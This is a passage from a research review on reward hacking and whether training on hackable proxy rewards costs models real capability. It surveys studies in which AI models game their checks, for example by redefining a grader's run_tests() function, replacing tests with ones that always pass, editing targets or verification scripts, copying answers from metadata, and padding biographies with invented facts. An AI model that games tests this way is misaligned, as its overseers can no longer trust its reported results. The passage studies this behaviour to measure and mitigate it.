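The clearest case is a highway with an on-ramp, where the true reward favours short commutes and the proxy favours high average velocity. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled, which slowed the cars on the highway slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, and all 21 travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 25 and the average velocity rises to 23.8, even though the passengers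 on the ramp never arrive.

In the COVID environment, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, before the public could see signs of an outbreak. This kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but it also caused political damage that the proxy did not include.

The glucose result depends heavily on which score counts as the true reward. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues assumed that an emergency visit costs $1,350 and a unit of insulin costs $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units. The larger networks' treatment still cost more overall, so they scored worse on the true reward even though their patients were healthier.

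Increasing network size was not always harmful. In the Riverraid task with a shooting penalty, the proxy rewarded survival and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more points for passing checkpoints. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, which earned them a high proxy reward.

### Other measures of capability

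Pan and colleagues varied what they call optimisation power, the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They acknowledge that a larger network is not always more capable, so they repeated the test with three other inputs.

The first was training time in Riverraid, with a proxy that penalised jerky movement too little. The true reward rose and then fell as training continued. The table above, which mainly reflects network size, lists what appears to be the same proxy as harmless. So whether a proxy looks safe for more capable agents can depend on which input, such as training time or network size, is used to measure capability.

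The other two inputs were the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In the traffic environment, the experimenters rounded each acceleration to progressively finer increments. In the COVID environment, they tested more of the population for infection. The true reward fell in both, though only slightly in the second, while the proxy reward stayed about the same. These results are weaker evidence that capability causes hacking, because the extra precision and information did not make the agents visibly better at the reward they trained on.

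### What a run on the true reward would add

Pan and colleagues trained their agents on the proxies and evaluated them on the true reward. They did not report results for matching agents trained on the true reward, so their curves show M(P; I) but not M(I; I).

One conclusion does not need the missing runs. A wide network can copy a narrow one by setting the weights of its extra units to zero. If Π_c is the set of policies that a network of width c can represent, the set can only grow with c, and so can the best true reward available in it:

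max J_I(π) over Π_c never falls as c rises.

A larger set of policies may contain a better way to cheat, so the true reward of the policy that does best on the proxy can fall. The drop in the traffic case therefore does not mean that large networks were unable to represent good driving, which required very little capacity. Pan and colleagues later built a test for detecting bad policies, and their trusted example for this task, chosen for its acceptable true reward, was a network with a hidden layer of four units.

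But training does not always find the best policy that a network can represent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true reward of proxy-trained agents falls from 70 to 40 as their networks grow. If agents trained on the true reward improve from 75 to 90 over the same sizes, using the proxy lowers the true reward by 5 points for the smallest networks and 50 for the largest. If they drop from 75 to 45, using the proxy lowers it by only 5 points at both sizes, and the problem is that large networks train badly in this environment. The proxy reward rose with network size in Pan and colleagues' main experiments, which makes the second explanation less likely there but does not show how much using the proxy lowered the true reward.

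### Correlated proxies

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) supplies some of the missing runs. Pan and colleagues had found that agents hacked even when the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated, and Laidlaw and colleagues define a reasonable proxy as one with such a correlation. They measure it over the states and actions visited by a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour, such as typical human driving. A proxy is r-correlated if this correlation equals r, where r is above zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

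This definition is much more permissive than unhackability, since the two rewards can disagree by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. It also sets a threshold that Pan and colleagues' curves lack, so a large network that scores below a small one is not hacking if it still beats the base policy. One weakness is that the definition does not require a high proxy reward, so an agent that learned nothing from training could fall below the base policy and count as a hacker.

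Laidlaw and colleagues used versions of the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, along with the tomato-watering gridworld. In each, they trained one policy on the proxy and another on the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
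| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every environment, policies trained on the true reward did better than the base policy, while those trained on the proxy did worse. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve on ordinary behaviour in these tasks, and the proxy-trained policies failed because of the choice of reward. M(I; I) and M(P; I) differ widely, so training invariance fails for performance. It is unclear whether it also fails for capability, because the proxy-trained driver was tested on a road where it could still stop on the ramp.

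These runs do not complete the curves in Pan and colleagues' 2022 study, which need a true-reward run at each network size. Laidlaw and colleagues instead varied the penalty for departing from the base policy. In the glucose environment, they also reversed the roles of the rewards, so that the true reward measures the patient's health and the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that spends more to keep the patient safer scores badly under Pan and colleagues' true reward but could score well under Laidlaw and colleagues' true reward.

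The gridworld results also show that M(I; I) is only a measure of performance. One policy trained on the proxy, with a penalty for visiting different states and actions from the base policy, scored 9.17. Training on the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues included as an upper limit, scored 8.54. The true-reward runs had not found the best policy available, so their score is a lower bound on what an agent can do in that environment.

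The penalty comes from a theorem about how far a correlation can be trusted. Let π₀ be the base policy, σ_I and σ_P the standard deviations of the two rewards under it, and χ² a measure of how far the visit counts of a policy π have moved from those of π₀. If π visits only states and actions that π₀ also visits, then

(J_I(π) − J_I(π₀))/σ_I ≥ (1/r) × [(J_P(π) − J_P(π₀))/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The first term in the brackets is the gain on the proxy, and the second grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. With r = 0.8, a policy that gains one standard deviation on the proxy at χ² = 1.44 must gain at least 0.35 on the true reward. If a policy gains two standard deviations on the proxy but moves to χ² = 16, the lower bound is −0.5, so its true reward may have fallen. A stronger optimiser can reach policies further from the base policy, where a high proxy reward guarantees less. This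 fits the pattern in Pan and colleagues' experiments, though the theorem does not imply that the true reward falls once the guarantee is gone.

### Larger language models against a fixed gold reward

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained language models using reward models, which are networks that predict which answers people would prefer. A large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. In this case, they did not train a policy on the true reward, because they found that enough optimisation could hack the large reward model too. When the intended objective is itself a learned approximation, M(I; I) may be another proxy score.

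Their setup follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which varied the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues used one reward model as the gold standard, trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, and optimised language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. Each model's gold score rose and then fell. The larger model gained less from optimisation. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting behaviour, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models, so the fivefold increase in size did not bring more hacking.

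Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The difference from Pan and colleagues' results may also arise because their agents learned to drive or treat patients from the proxy reward alone, while a language model has learned most of what it can do before either reward is applied.

### Comparisons between finished models

More recent studies compare finished models from different developers, so the experimenter looks up or measures capability instead of setting it. In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues used MMLU scores as the measure. Models with higher scores had smaller gaps, mainly because they did better on the hidden tests.

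Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Failures to make features work together were far more common, especially among weaker models. In one SQL database, separate pieces of code handled each type of query but shared no information about columns and tables. The program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately hacking.

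Zhao and colleagues also changed the visible tests while keeping the hidden tests the same. Adding combinations of features to the visible tests cut the gap on the SQL database task from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do much of the work once the tests rewarded it. The same kind of change widened the gap by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely affected it on several others. They suggest that richer tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal, and can widen the gap when the combined features are hard to build.

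The final hidden score of the compiler that memorised test inputs understates the agent's ability. That compiler passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program kept the version with the higher visible score, so the final hidden score was zero even though the agent could write a compiler that passed at least 43% of the hidden tests.

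*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured hacking more directly. The benchmark gives models a shell, a Python interpreter and multi-step jobs in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction. Rules flag exploits in the record of each run, such as editing a verification script, reading the grader's files or inventing the output of a skipped step. A separate grader recomputes the correct answer outside the model's reach. A model that tries honestly and fails therefore gets a low task score but isn't counted as hacking.

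Thaman mainly compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. V3 exploited the environment in 0.6% of runs (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). Their success rates were much closer, at 77.8% and 81.2%. Thaman calls the comparison observational because the models differ in their whole post-training, not only in the use of reinforcement learning.

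The rates for individual task types deserve less weight. Each model faced ten six-step instances of each type, plus 35 longer chains of tasks in total. Even if every chain had belonged to the same type, a single exploit would have produced a rate above 1%, but the reported rates for V3 are lower than that, ranging from 0.4% to 0.8%.

The similar success rates do not prove similar honest ability either. A run can be both correct and exploitative, as when OpenAI's o3 copied the right answers from a metadata file. If R1-Zero's success and exploit rates cover the same runs, its share of honest successes could be from 67.3%, if every exploiting run also gave a correct answer, to 81.2%, if none did. For V3, the range is 77.2% to 77.8%. R1-Zero, which hacks more, could therefore be slightly better than V3 at honest work or about ten points worse.

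### Whether the trends conflict

Larger networks often did worse on the true reward in Pan and colleagues' study, while stronger models did better on the hidden tests in SpecBench. The likeliest explanation is that the studies differ in how much proxy reward an honest solution earns. Every SpecBench task has a reference program that passes all of the visible and hidden tests, so a model that can build the real system gives up no proxy reward by doing so. In Pan and colleagues' merging task, a car that merges politely earns less proxy reward than one that stops on the ramp, however well it drives. More capability therefore helps an agent find the honest solution in SpecBench but a better exploit in the merging task.

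The gap that SpecBench measures can also rise or fall as models improve. Agents whose C compilers did not work at all had a gap of zero because they failed both sets of tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four increasingly skilled models pass 0%, 60%, 100% and 100% of the visible tests and 0%, 20%, 40% and 80% of the hidden ones. Their gaps are 0, 40, 60 and 20 points. These gaps would suggest that capability increases hacking across the first three models but reduces it between the last two. Most of SpecBench's models are like the last two.

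Across the 13 models in Thaman's study, the correlation between task success and exploitation, calculated from the published rates, is about 0.26, which is not clearly different from zero in so small a sample. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate (88.5% and 87.9%) but exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%, a difference that overall skill does not explain. Within each of four developers, the model with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning had the higher exploit rate, though these models also differ in other ways.

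Both benchmarks suggest that reward hacking depends on how hard a task is relative to the model's ability. Thaman made the tasks harder to complete honestly without changing the available exploits, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9% to 22.3% and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0% to 1.2%, although increases as small as Claude's are not significant on their own. In SpecBench, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. Program size predicted the gap only loosely (R² = 0.21), and larger programs also leave more room for honest mistakes.

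The choice of task can reverse the order of models. In an appendix to SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues report an earlier study of theirs with separate tasks and results. A run counted as hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. On GPU programs, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest hacking rate (84.0%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (81.0%) and GPT-5.1-Codex (70.5%). On algorithm problems the order was reversed, with rates of 33.3%, 43.3% and 55.7% respectively, though the uncertainty was large. No ranking of these three models by general capability could predict both orders.

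### Equal inputs and unequal skills

None of these comparisons shows that models of the same size, or with the same exam score, learn the same skills from different rewards. In the traffic environment, a network trained on commute time has to practise finding a gap and merging onto the highway. A network of the same size trained on velocity may learn early that stopping gives a higher reward. It would then rarely practise merging and might never learn to do it well.

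To tell whether a network cannot merge or can merge but stops, an experimenter could test both networks on a road where stopping on the ramp earns no reward and measure how much more training each needs to merge well. If the velocity-trained network needed as much training as an untrained one, its size would have been a poor guide to its skill.

The DeepSeek pair raises the same problem for language models. The two share a base model, but post-training can add or remove skills as well as change the tendency to exploit. Thaman also tested a hardened version of the benchmark, with stricter checks and less access to the grader's files. Averaged over all models, exploitation fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most models evidently did not depend on exploits for their scores. The average does not show whether this was also true of R1-Zero, which exploited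 most often.

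## Matched training runs with the loophole open and closed

A matched experiment can isolate the effect of the reward, which a comparison of the two DeepSeek models could not do. The experimenter trains two copies of one model on the same problems, with the same method and number of updates, but leaves a loophole open for only one of them. If the copies differ consistently across repeated runs, the loophole is the likely cause.

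### Steps of the experiment

A full version of the experiment has five steps:

1. Test the untrained model on held-out problems with the loophole closed.
2. Train one copy with the loophole closed (the clean run) and another with it open.
3. Test both copies with the loophole open and count how often each one hacks.
4. Test both copies with the loophole closed and count how many problems each one solves.
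5. Repeat the training with several seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the problems.

Step 4 tests training invariance. The loophole stays closed for both copies because a score taken with it open can miss ability that a model has but does not use, as in the earlier invented example. Even the score from step 4 is only a lower limit on capability.

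If the loophole copy solves fewer problems than the clean copy, the untrained model's score helps explain why. If the loophole copy still solves more than the untrained model, it has probably learned less than it could have. If it solves fewer, training has either reduced its skill or made it less likely to use that skill.

### Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran this experiment with Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. They trained it on 992 medium and hard problems from the programming practice site LeetCode and had it answer without writing out its reasoning first. A solution that passed the tests earned 3 points, and code that compiled earned another 0.5.

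The grader checks each solution by calling a function named run_tests(). With the loophole open, a model can replace the grader's version by defining its own function with that name, and its solution then only has to pass the new function's checks. The prompt includes the function's name but not the fact that the model can replace it. Some replacements returned immediately without checking anything. Others printed the results instead of testing them, or contained test cases that matched the model's own wrong answers. A successful hack earned 3.5 points, the same as a correct solution, while a solution that compiled but failed without a hack earned 0.5.

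An earlier version of the experiment ran for 200 GRPO steps, with three seeds for each kind of run. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. After training, the loophole models hacked about 79% of the time and the clean models about 0%. These final rates come from a test in which the function had a different name than in training, so the loophole models had learned more than to write the words "run_tests".

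In another 14% of cases, the loophole models wrote a correct solution and replaced the test function anyway. They therefore solved between 14% and 21% of the problems with the loophole open. The untrained model they started from solved about 12%. There is no sign in these runs that the loophole models had become worse at programming, although correct solutions were becoming rarer towards the end of some runs.

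Wong and colleagues then trained for 400 steps with ten seeds. They classed a run as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers during training, which was true of all ten loophole runs. When the loophole was disabled for the test, accuracy was lower in runs that had discovered the hack, and it suffered more when the training problems were harder. This is evidence against training invariance, since every model took the same test and hacking could not raise its score.

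Wong and colleagues also trained models on an easier problem set of the same size. The untrained model solved 49% of these problems, compared with 20% of the standard set. Only 60% of the loophole runs on the easier set became hacking runs, and hacking became dominant about 70 steps later on average than on the standard set. Models trained on the easier set also scored about 4 points higher on the common test problems, even when they hacked. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge degenerates less when the problems are easier. The results also fit a milder explanation, in which a hacking model forgets little but stops learning the task, so a model that discovers the hack later has had more time to learn from correct solutions. Doubling the training to 800 steps barely changed the scores on the easier set, which also fits this explanation.

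When only some of the loophole runs hack, the measured difference in capability depends on which runs the experimenter compares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs with the loophole closed average 23%, six of ten loophole runs hack and score 15%, and the other four don't hack and score 23%. The ten loophole runs average 18.2%, so leaving the loophole open lowers the average score by 4.8 points. The hacking runs alone are 8 points behind. The 8-point figure describes hacking models, but chance or slow progress on the task may have determined which runs began to hack, so the groups being compared no longer differ only in the loophole.

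The two kinds of run also differed slightly in their prompts, since only the loophole prompts contained the sentence naming the evaluation function. The clean models therefore trained on prompts more like those of the closed-loophole test, which may have given them a small advantage. Including the sentence in both kinds of run, and protecting the function only in the clean runs, would remove this difference.

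### How a rare hack takes over

At the start of training, correct solutions outnumbered attempted hacks by more than 200 to 1. When correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, the simple single-problem model described earlier predicts that training will favour whichever is more common. Yet in the earlier version of the experiment, hacking took over within about 80 to 100 steps.

One reason is that the 20% average includes problems the model almost never solves. If the model gives 16 answers to such a problem, and one is a hack while the rest are honest failures, the hack is the only rewarded answer and gets an advantage of 3.87. On an easier problem, where 12 answers are correct, one is a hack and three fail, the same hack gets an advantage of 0.48. The hack therefore gets about eight times as much reinforcement on the harder problem. The same few lines of code also work on every problem,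 while learning to solve one problem may help little with the next. This may be why easier problems delayed hacking in the experiment.

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when hacking took over in 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach this point sooner. For the same initial model, the onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers sampled for each problem.

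Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict the onset. For each problem, it starts with the probabilities that the untrained model will give a correct answer, a hack or something else. It then repeatedly samples answers and updates these probabilities, and an outcome on one problem can change the model's behaviour on others. After fitting the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, they tested it on eight new training set-ups for the larger one. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. The median of five real runs was a less accurate predictor, differing from the median of five other runs of the same set-up by 23.5%.

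Two loophole runs with the same model, data and number of steps can contain very different amounts of honest practice, because hacking may take over early in one and late in the other. This difference affects measured skill. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to find orderings of the same problems that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over. In real training runs, these orderings also improved performance on the task. The improvement is consistent with the effect of more honest practice, although the new order may also have helped directly.

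A loophole run is a poor measure of what "training on the proxy" does in general, because a small change to the model, the problems or the training set-up can determine whether the model hacks for most of the run or hardly at all.

### Penalised runs that beat the clean run

The earlier LeetCode experiment also included models trained with the loophole open but penalized for every hack. The researchers identified the hacks with the real tests, so the labels were always right. These models hacked about as rarely as the untrained model. In the test with the loophole closed, they solved more problems than the clean models (p < 0.01), which the researchers had not expected.

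The result is puzzling because the penalty made the two rewards almost identical. The penalty equaled the 3 points for passing the tests, so a hack earned 3.5 − 3 = 0.5, the same as an honest failure. A correct solution earned 3.5 in both kinds of run. The rewards differed only for correct solutions that failed the model's own faulty tests. These solutions lost points only when the loophole was open.

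The researchers suggested that the clean models might have been attempting something like hacking without being detected, or that hacking goes along with poor reasoning. But if the clean models did write useless test functions, their reward for doing so was the same as in the penalised runs. The reward alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. The prompts could explain it, because only the penalised models trained with the sentence naming the evaluation function. Naming the function that will run the code may lead a model to write more careful solutions, though nobody has tested this.

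Chance could also explain the advantage. The researchers averaged each model's scores over three seeds and ten samples per problem, then compared the averages problem by problem. This tests whether these particular runs differ across problems, but it doesn't measure how much a new set of runs would vary. Models also beat the clean runs when the researchers simply left hacks out of the updates. But both comparisons used the same three clean runs, so if those runs scored low by chance, both methods would look good. Wong and colleagues used ten seeds and concluded that no intervention fully stopped hacking without affecting performance, which casts some doubt on the earlier advantage.

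These comparisons use the clean run, with the loophole closed, as the baseline for measuring lost capability. If clean runs fall short of what the model could learn from the intended reward, a model trained with the loophole open may match them and still have missed some of the available skill.

### Medical questions and biographies

Wong and colleagues repeated the experiment on two tasks that don't involve coding. In the medical task, the model answers a patient's question and earns 1 point if its answer agrees with a physician's. With the loophole open, the patient also suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. A wrong answer that agrees with the patient earns 0.5 points.

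A correct answer always earns more than a hack here, but a weak model can still score higher by hacking. A model that always agrees with the patient earns 1 point half of the time and 0.5 the other half, an average of 0.75. An honest model that ignored the suggestions would have to be right about 75% of the time to earn as much, and Qwen3-4B began with an accuracy of about 25% on the training questions. Wong and colleagues measured its skill on questions with no suggested diagnosis, so it had nothing to agree with. This closes the loophole completely and leaves no test function for the model to try to replace.

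In the other task, the model writes a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The intended objective adds scores for detail, correctness and quality with equal weight. Detail is the number of checkable claims divided by 15, capped at 1. Correctness is the share of those claims that a Wikipedia extract supports, and quality is a rating by another language model. A penalty lowers the total if the writing is too simple. The proxy reward is the same except that detail counts twice. The table gives average scores on held-out names, with ten runs for each kind of training. The last row adds the three scores.

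| Score | Before training | Clean runs | Loophole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Correctness | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Quality | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.46 |

The loophole models filled their biographies with invented dates, awards and institutions, but still scored higher than the clean models on the intended objective, at 1.46 compared with at most about 1.40. The clean models' figure is an upper bound because the term for simple writing can only lower a total. A researcher who compared only the totals would conclude that training on the proxy had made the model better at writing biographies.

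A rough calculation suggests why the clean models did not find this strategy. Their biographies contained about 5.6 checkable claims, of which about 2.7 had support. Padding a biography to 15 claims would raise the total under either reward, because it would add 0.63 for detail and lower correctness by only about 0.31, with some loss of quality. But the first invented claim would raise detail by 0.07 and lower correctness by about the same amount, so the total would barely change under the clean reward. Under the proxy, which counts detail twice, the same claim would raise the total by about 0.06.

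Closing the known loophole restored the equal weights, but those weights still reward invention if there is enough of it, so the intended objective in this task has its own loophole. The three separate scores are therefore more informative than their total.

The fall in correctness from 0.23 to 0.11 does not prove that the loophole models lost knowledge. They gave about 1.6 supported claims per biography, compared with 1.0 before training and 2.7 after clean training, as roughly estimated by multiplying the average number of claims by the average share with support. Some of their other claims may also have been true, because the checker counted a claim as unsupported if the extract did not mention it. Direct questions about each person would better measure what the models know.

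### Models that never use the loophole

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues left the loophole open for eight models from the Qwen and Llama families. Each model had to combine given numbers into an expression equal to a target, and could also edit the files containing the numbers and the test. When they trained the models directly with GRPO, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The other six improved at the real task. They almost never gave an answer on which the proxy and the intended objective disagreed, so training them on the proxy was nearly the same as training them on the intended objective.

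The results changed when the models first learned from examples written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers kept only the 15,599 examples that passed the test, about 1.2% of which were hacks. After this priming, several previously honest models began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up hacking 96.3% of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked despite the same priming.

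When hacking took over, the true reward levelled off in the two models that hacked without priming and fell in the primed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Khalifa and colleagues describe this as unlearning, in which hacking displaces real reasoning. However, they measured the true reward on answers the models gave with the loophole open. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tried a few combinations, replaced the test with one that always passes and left the expression empty. An empty expression gets a true reward of zero even if the model could have found the solution with more effort.

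The score also depended on how the experimenters sampled the answers. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct always chose its most likely next token, 96.3% of its answers were hacks, so at most 3.7% could be correct. When the same weights were sampled randomly at a temperature of 1, hacks fell to 85.0%, so up to 15% could be correct. To find out whether the model could still solve the problems, experimenters would need to test it with the loophole closed or the reward switched.

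Closing this loophole would require protecting the target as well as the test file. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always replaced the test, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct changed the target instead. When asked to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. If the experimenter made only the test file read-only, the 3B model could keep hacking, and its score would still understate what it could do.

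Khalifa and colleagues also made a matched comparison in which the loophole stayed open in both runs. They removed the hacks from the examples and repeated the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model then hardly hacked, and its true reward reached about 0.78, compared with at most 0.15 for the version that had seen the hacks. Both versions had the same proxy reward during reinforcement learning. The large difference in performance came from whether the model used the loophole, which the reward alone did not determine.

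### Comparing a model before and after training

Some studies compare a model before and after training on a hackable reward. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in coding environments that rewarded hacking. They found that teaching the model a set of principles beforehand, including one against gaming evaluations, did not stop it from learning to hack.

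Khursheed and colleagues measured hacking on ImpossibleBench, which takes tasks from the coding benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changes the tests to contradict the instructions. A model can pass only by hacking or by writing special cases for the tests. On the LiveCodeBench version, the hacking rate of gpt-oss-20b without the extra principles rose from 3% to 38%. These scores don't measure capability, since a perfect programmer who followed the instructions would score zero, so they also tested the models on the original tasks, which can be solved honestly.

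Even on honest tasks, comparing one model before and after training cannot replace a clean run, because training in a hackable coding environment also gives the model practice at coding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 40% of the original tasks before training and 43% afterwards, an apparent gain of 3 points. If a clean run of the same length would have raised its score to 50%, the loophole lowered its score by 7 points, which the before-and-after comparison would not show.

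The result can also vary between benchmarks. A model might improve at short programming problems because its training included many of them, and become worse at repairing large projects because it could earn the reward by hacking instead. Its average score over both could stay the same even though both abilities changed. Training invariance is therefore a claim about a particular benchmark, and equal scores on one benchmark are weak evidence of equal scores on another.

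### Why "no significant difference" does not mean the same

When there are few runs or scores vary widely between runs, even a substantial difference can fail to reach significance. Researchers still sometimes treat the absence of a significant difference as evidence that two scores are equal. In the earlier LeetCode experiment, a method counted as successful if its accuracy was not significantly lower than that of the clean runs. Wong and colleagues reasoned similarly when they found no significant differences between 400 and 800 steps of training on the easier problems and concluded that training had converged. Their scores were nearly identical, which supports the conclusion better than the lack of a significant difference does.

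An equivalence test is more useful. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the largest difference small enough to ignore, and then tests whether the data rule out differences beyond it in either direction. A common method uses the 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two averages. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the experimenter can reject a larger positive difference and a larger negative one, each at the 5% level.

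Suppose three clean runs solve 24%, 22% and 23% of the test problems, and three loophole runs solve 22%, 23% and 21%. These numbers are invented, and the loophole is closed in every test. The averages are 23% and 22%, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1 point. With n runs in each group, the interval is

(23 − 22) ± t × √(1²/n + 1²/n),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with 2n − 2 degrees of freedom. The experimenter has chosen a margin of 2 points. The table shows the result for three runs per group, and for ten runs with the same averages and spread.

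| Runs per group | Standard error | t | 90% interval for the difference | Difference shown | Equivalence shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.82 | 2.13 | −0.7 to 2.7 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.45 | 1.73 | 0.2 to 1.8 | Yes | Yes |

Three runs per group are too few to tell whether the loophole lowered accuracy. The interval includes zero but also extends beyond 2 points, so the effect could be absent or too large to ignore.

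With ten runs per group, the interval excludes zero (as does a 95% interval, from about 0.1 to 1.9), so the loophole models are probably slightly worse. The interval also lies entirely within the margin, so the difference is too small to matter by the experimenter's own standard. In this example, training invariance holds to within 2 points but not strictly.

The spread between runs can matter as much as the number of runs. If the standard deviation were 3 points instead of 1, the interval for ten runs per group would extend 2.3 points on either side of the observed difference, so it could not fit within a 2-point margin even if the two averages were identical. Loophole runs may well have a large spread, because hacking takes over at different times and in some runs never does. If the two groups have clearly different spreads, Welch's t-test is safer because it doesn't assume equal spreads.

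Using a larger test, such as ten answers to each of 1,000 problems, measures each trained model more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from having only three training runs. Another run with the same set-up could produce different results, so reducing that uncertainty requires training more models.

The equivalence margin should depend on how much the model gains from clean training. If an untrained model solves 12% of the problems and clean runs reach 23%, a 2-point shortfall is about 18% of the 11-point gain. If clean runs reach only 15%, the same shortfall is two thirds of the gain, and a loophole model could miss most of the improvement and still count as equivalent. The experimenter must also choose the margin before seeing the results, because almost any two groups of runs are equivalent within a wide enough margin.

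## Whether a model that hacks has lost the ability or stopped using it

Khalifa and colleagues measured true reward in Countdown-Code with the loophole open and saw it fall, which could mean that the models had lost the ability or had stopped using it.

An experimenter can try to tell lost ability from unused ability in four ways: restore the intended reward and watch how quickly honest solutions return, remove the evaluator so that there is nothing to hack, suppress hacking by altering the model's internal activations, or sample many answers to each problem and look for a correct one. Restoring the reward requires more training, which can teach the model the skill the experimenter hopes to detect. The other three methods leave the weights unchanged, so any ability they reveal was already there.

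### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Earlier researchers faced a similar question with game-playing agents. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It earned little reward but still avoided enemies and obstacles. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities in the new environment but pursued the wrong goal. If it had died or got stuck, that would have shown a failure of capability. Agents trained with randomly placed coins in 2% of levels did much better, which suggests that the original agent lacked the right goal rather than the skill.

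The training reward in CoinRun was correct, so this is not reward hacking, but the low test score is ambiguous in the same way. To resolve the ambiguity, Langosco and colleagues adapted a method that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. One treats the path as the pursuit of some reward R, and the other as the output of a fixed rule d that pursues nothing. With η as the prior weight of each reward or rule, the probabilities of the path are

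p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d).

If the test reward is low but p_agent is higher than p_device on average, the agent is competently pursuing another goal. Langosco and colleagues tried this test in a small gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal.

| Behaviour in the test | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of pursuing a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
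| Goes to where the goal was in training | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test correctly separated the misdirected agent from the incompetent one. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

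Another problem with the test is that competent reward hacking is weak evidence of competence at the intended task. Running to the end of a CoinRun level takes much the same skills as running to the coin, but a model can override a test function without being able to write the program that the function checks.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the requirement that the model be capable of the intended task in the test environment. The paper provisionally defines a model as capable of a task if tuning it to perform the task well takes little effort compared with learning the task from scratch. The tuning can be a better prompt or a small amount of further training. By this standard, fast recovery is evidence of capability only if an untrained model would have learned more slowly.

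The distinction also affects which remedy would work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans using a learned model of its environment. Making that model more accurate should help an incompetent agent, but an agent with a biased idea of what is rewarding would only become better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### Restoring the intended reward

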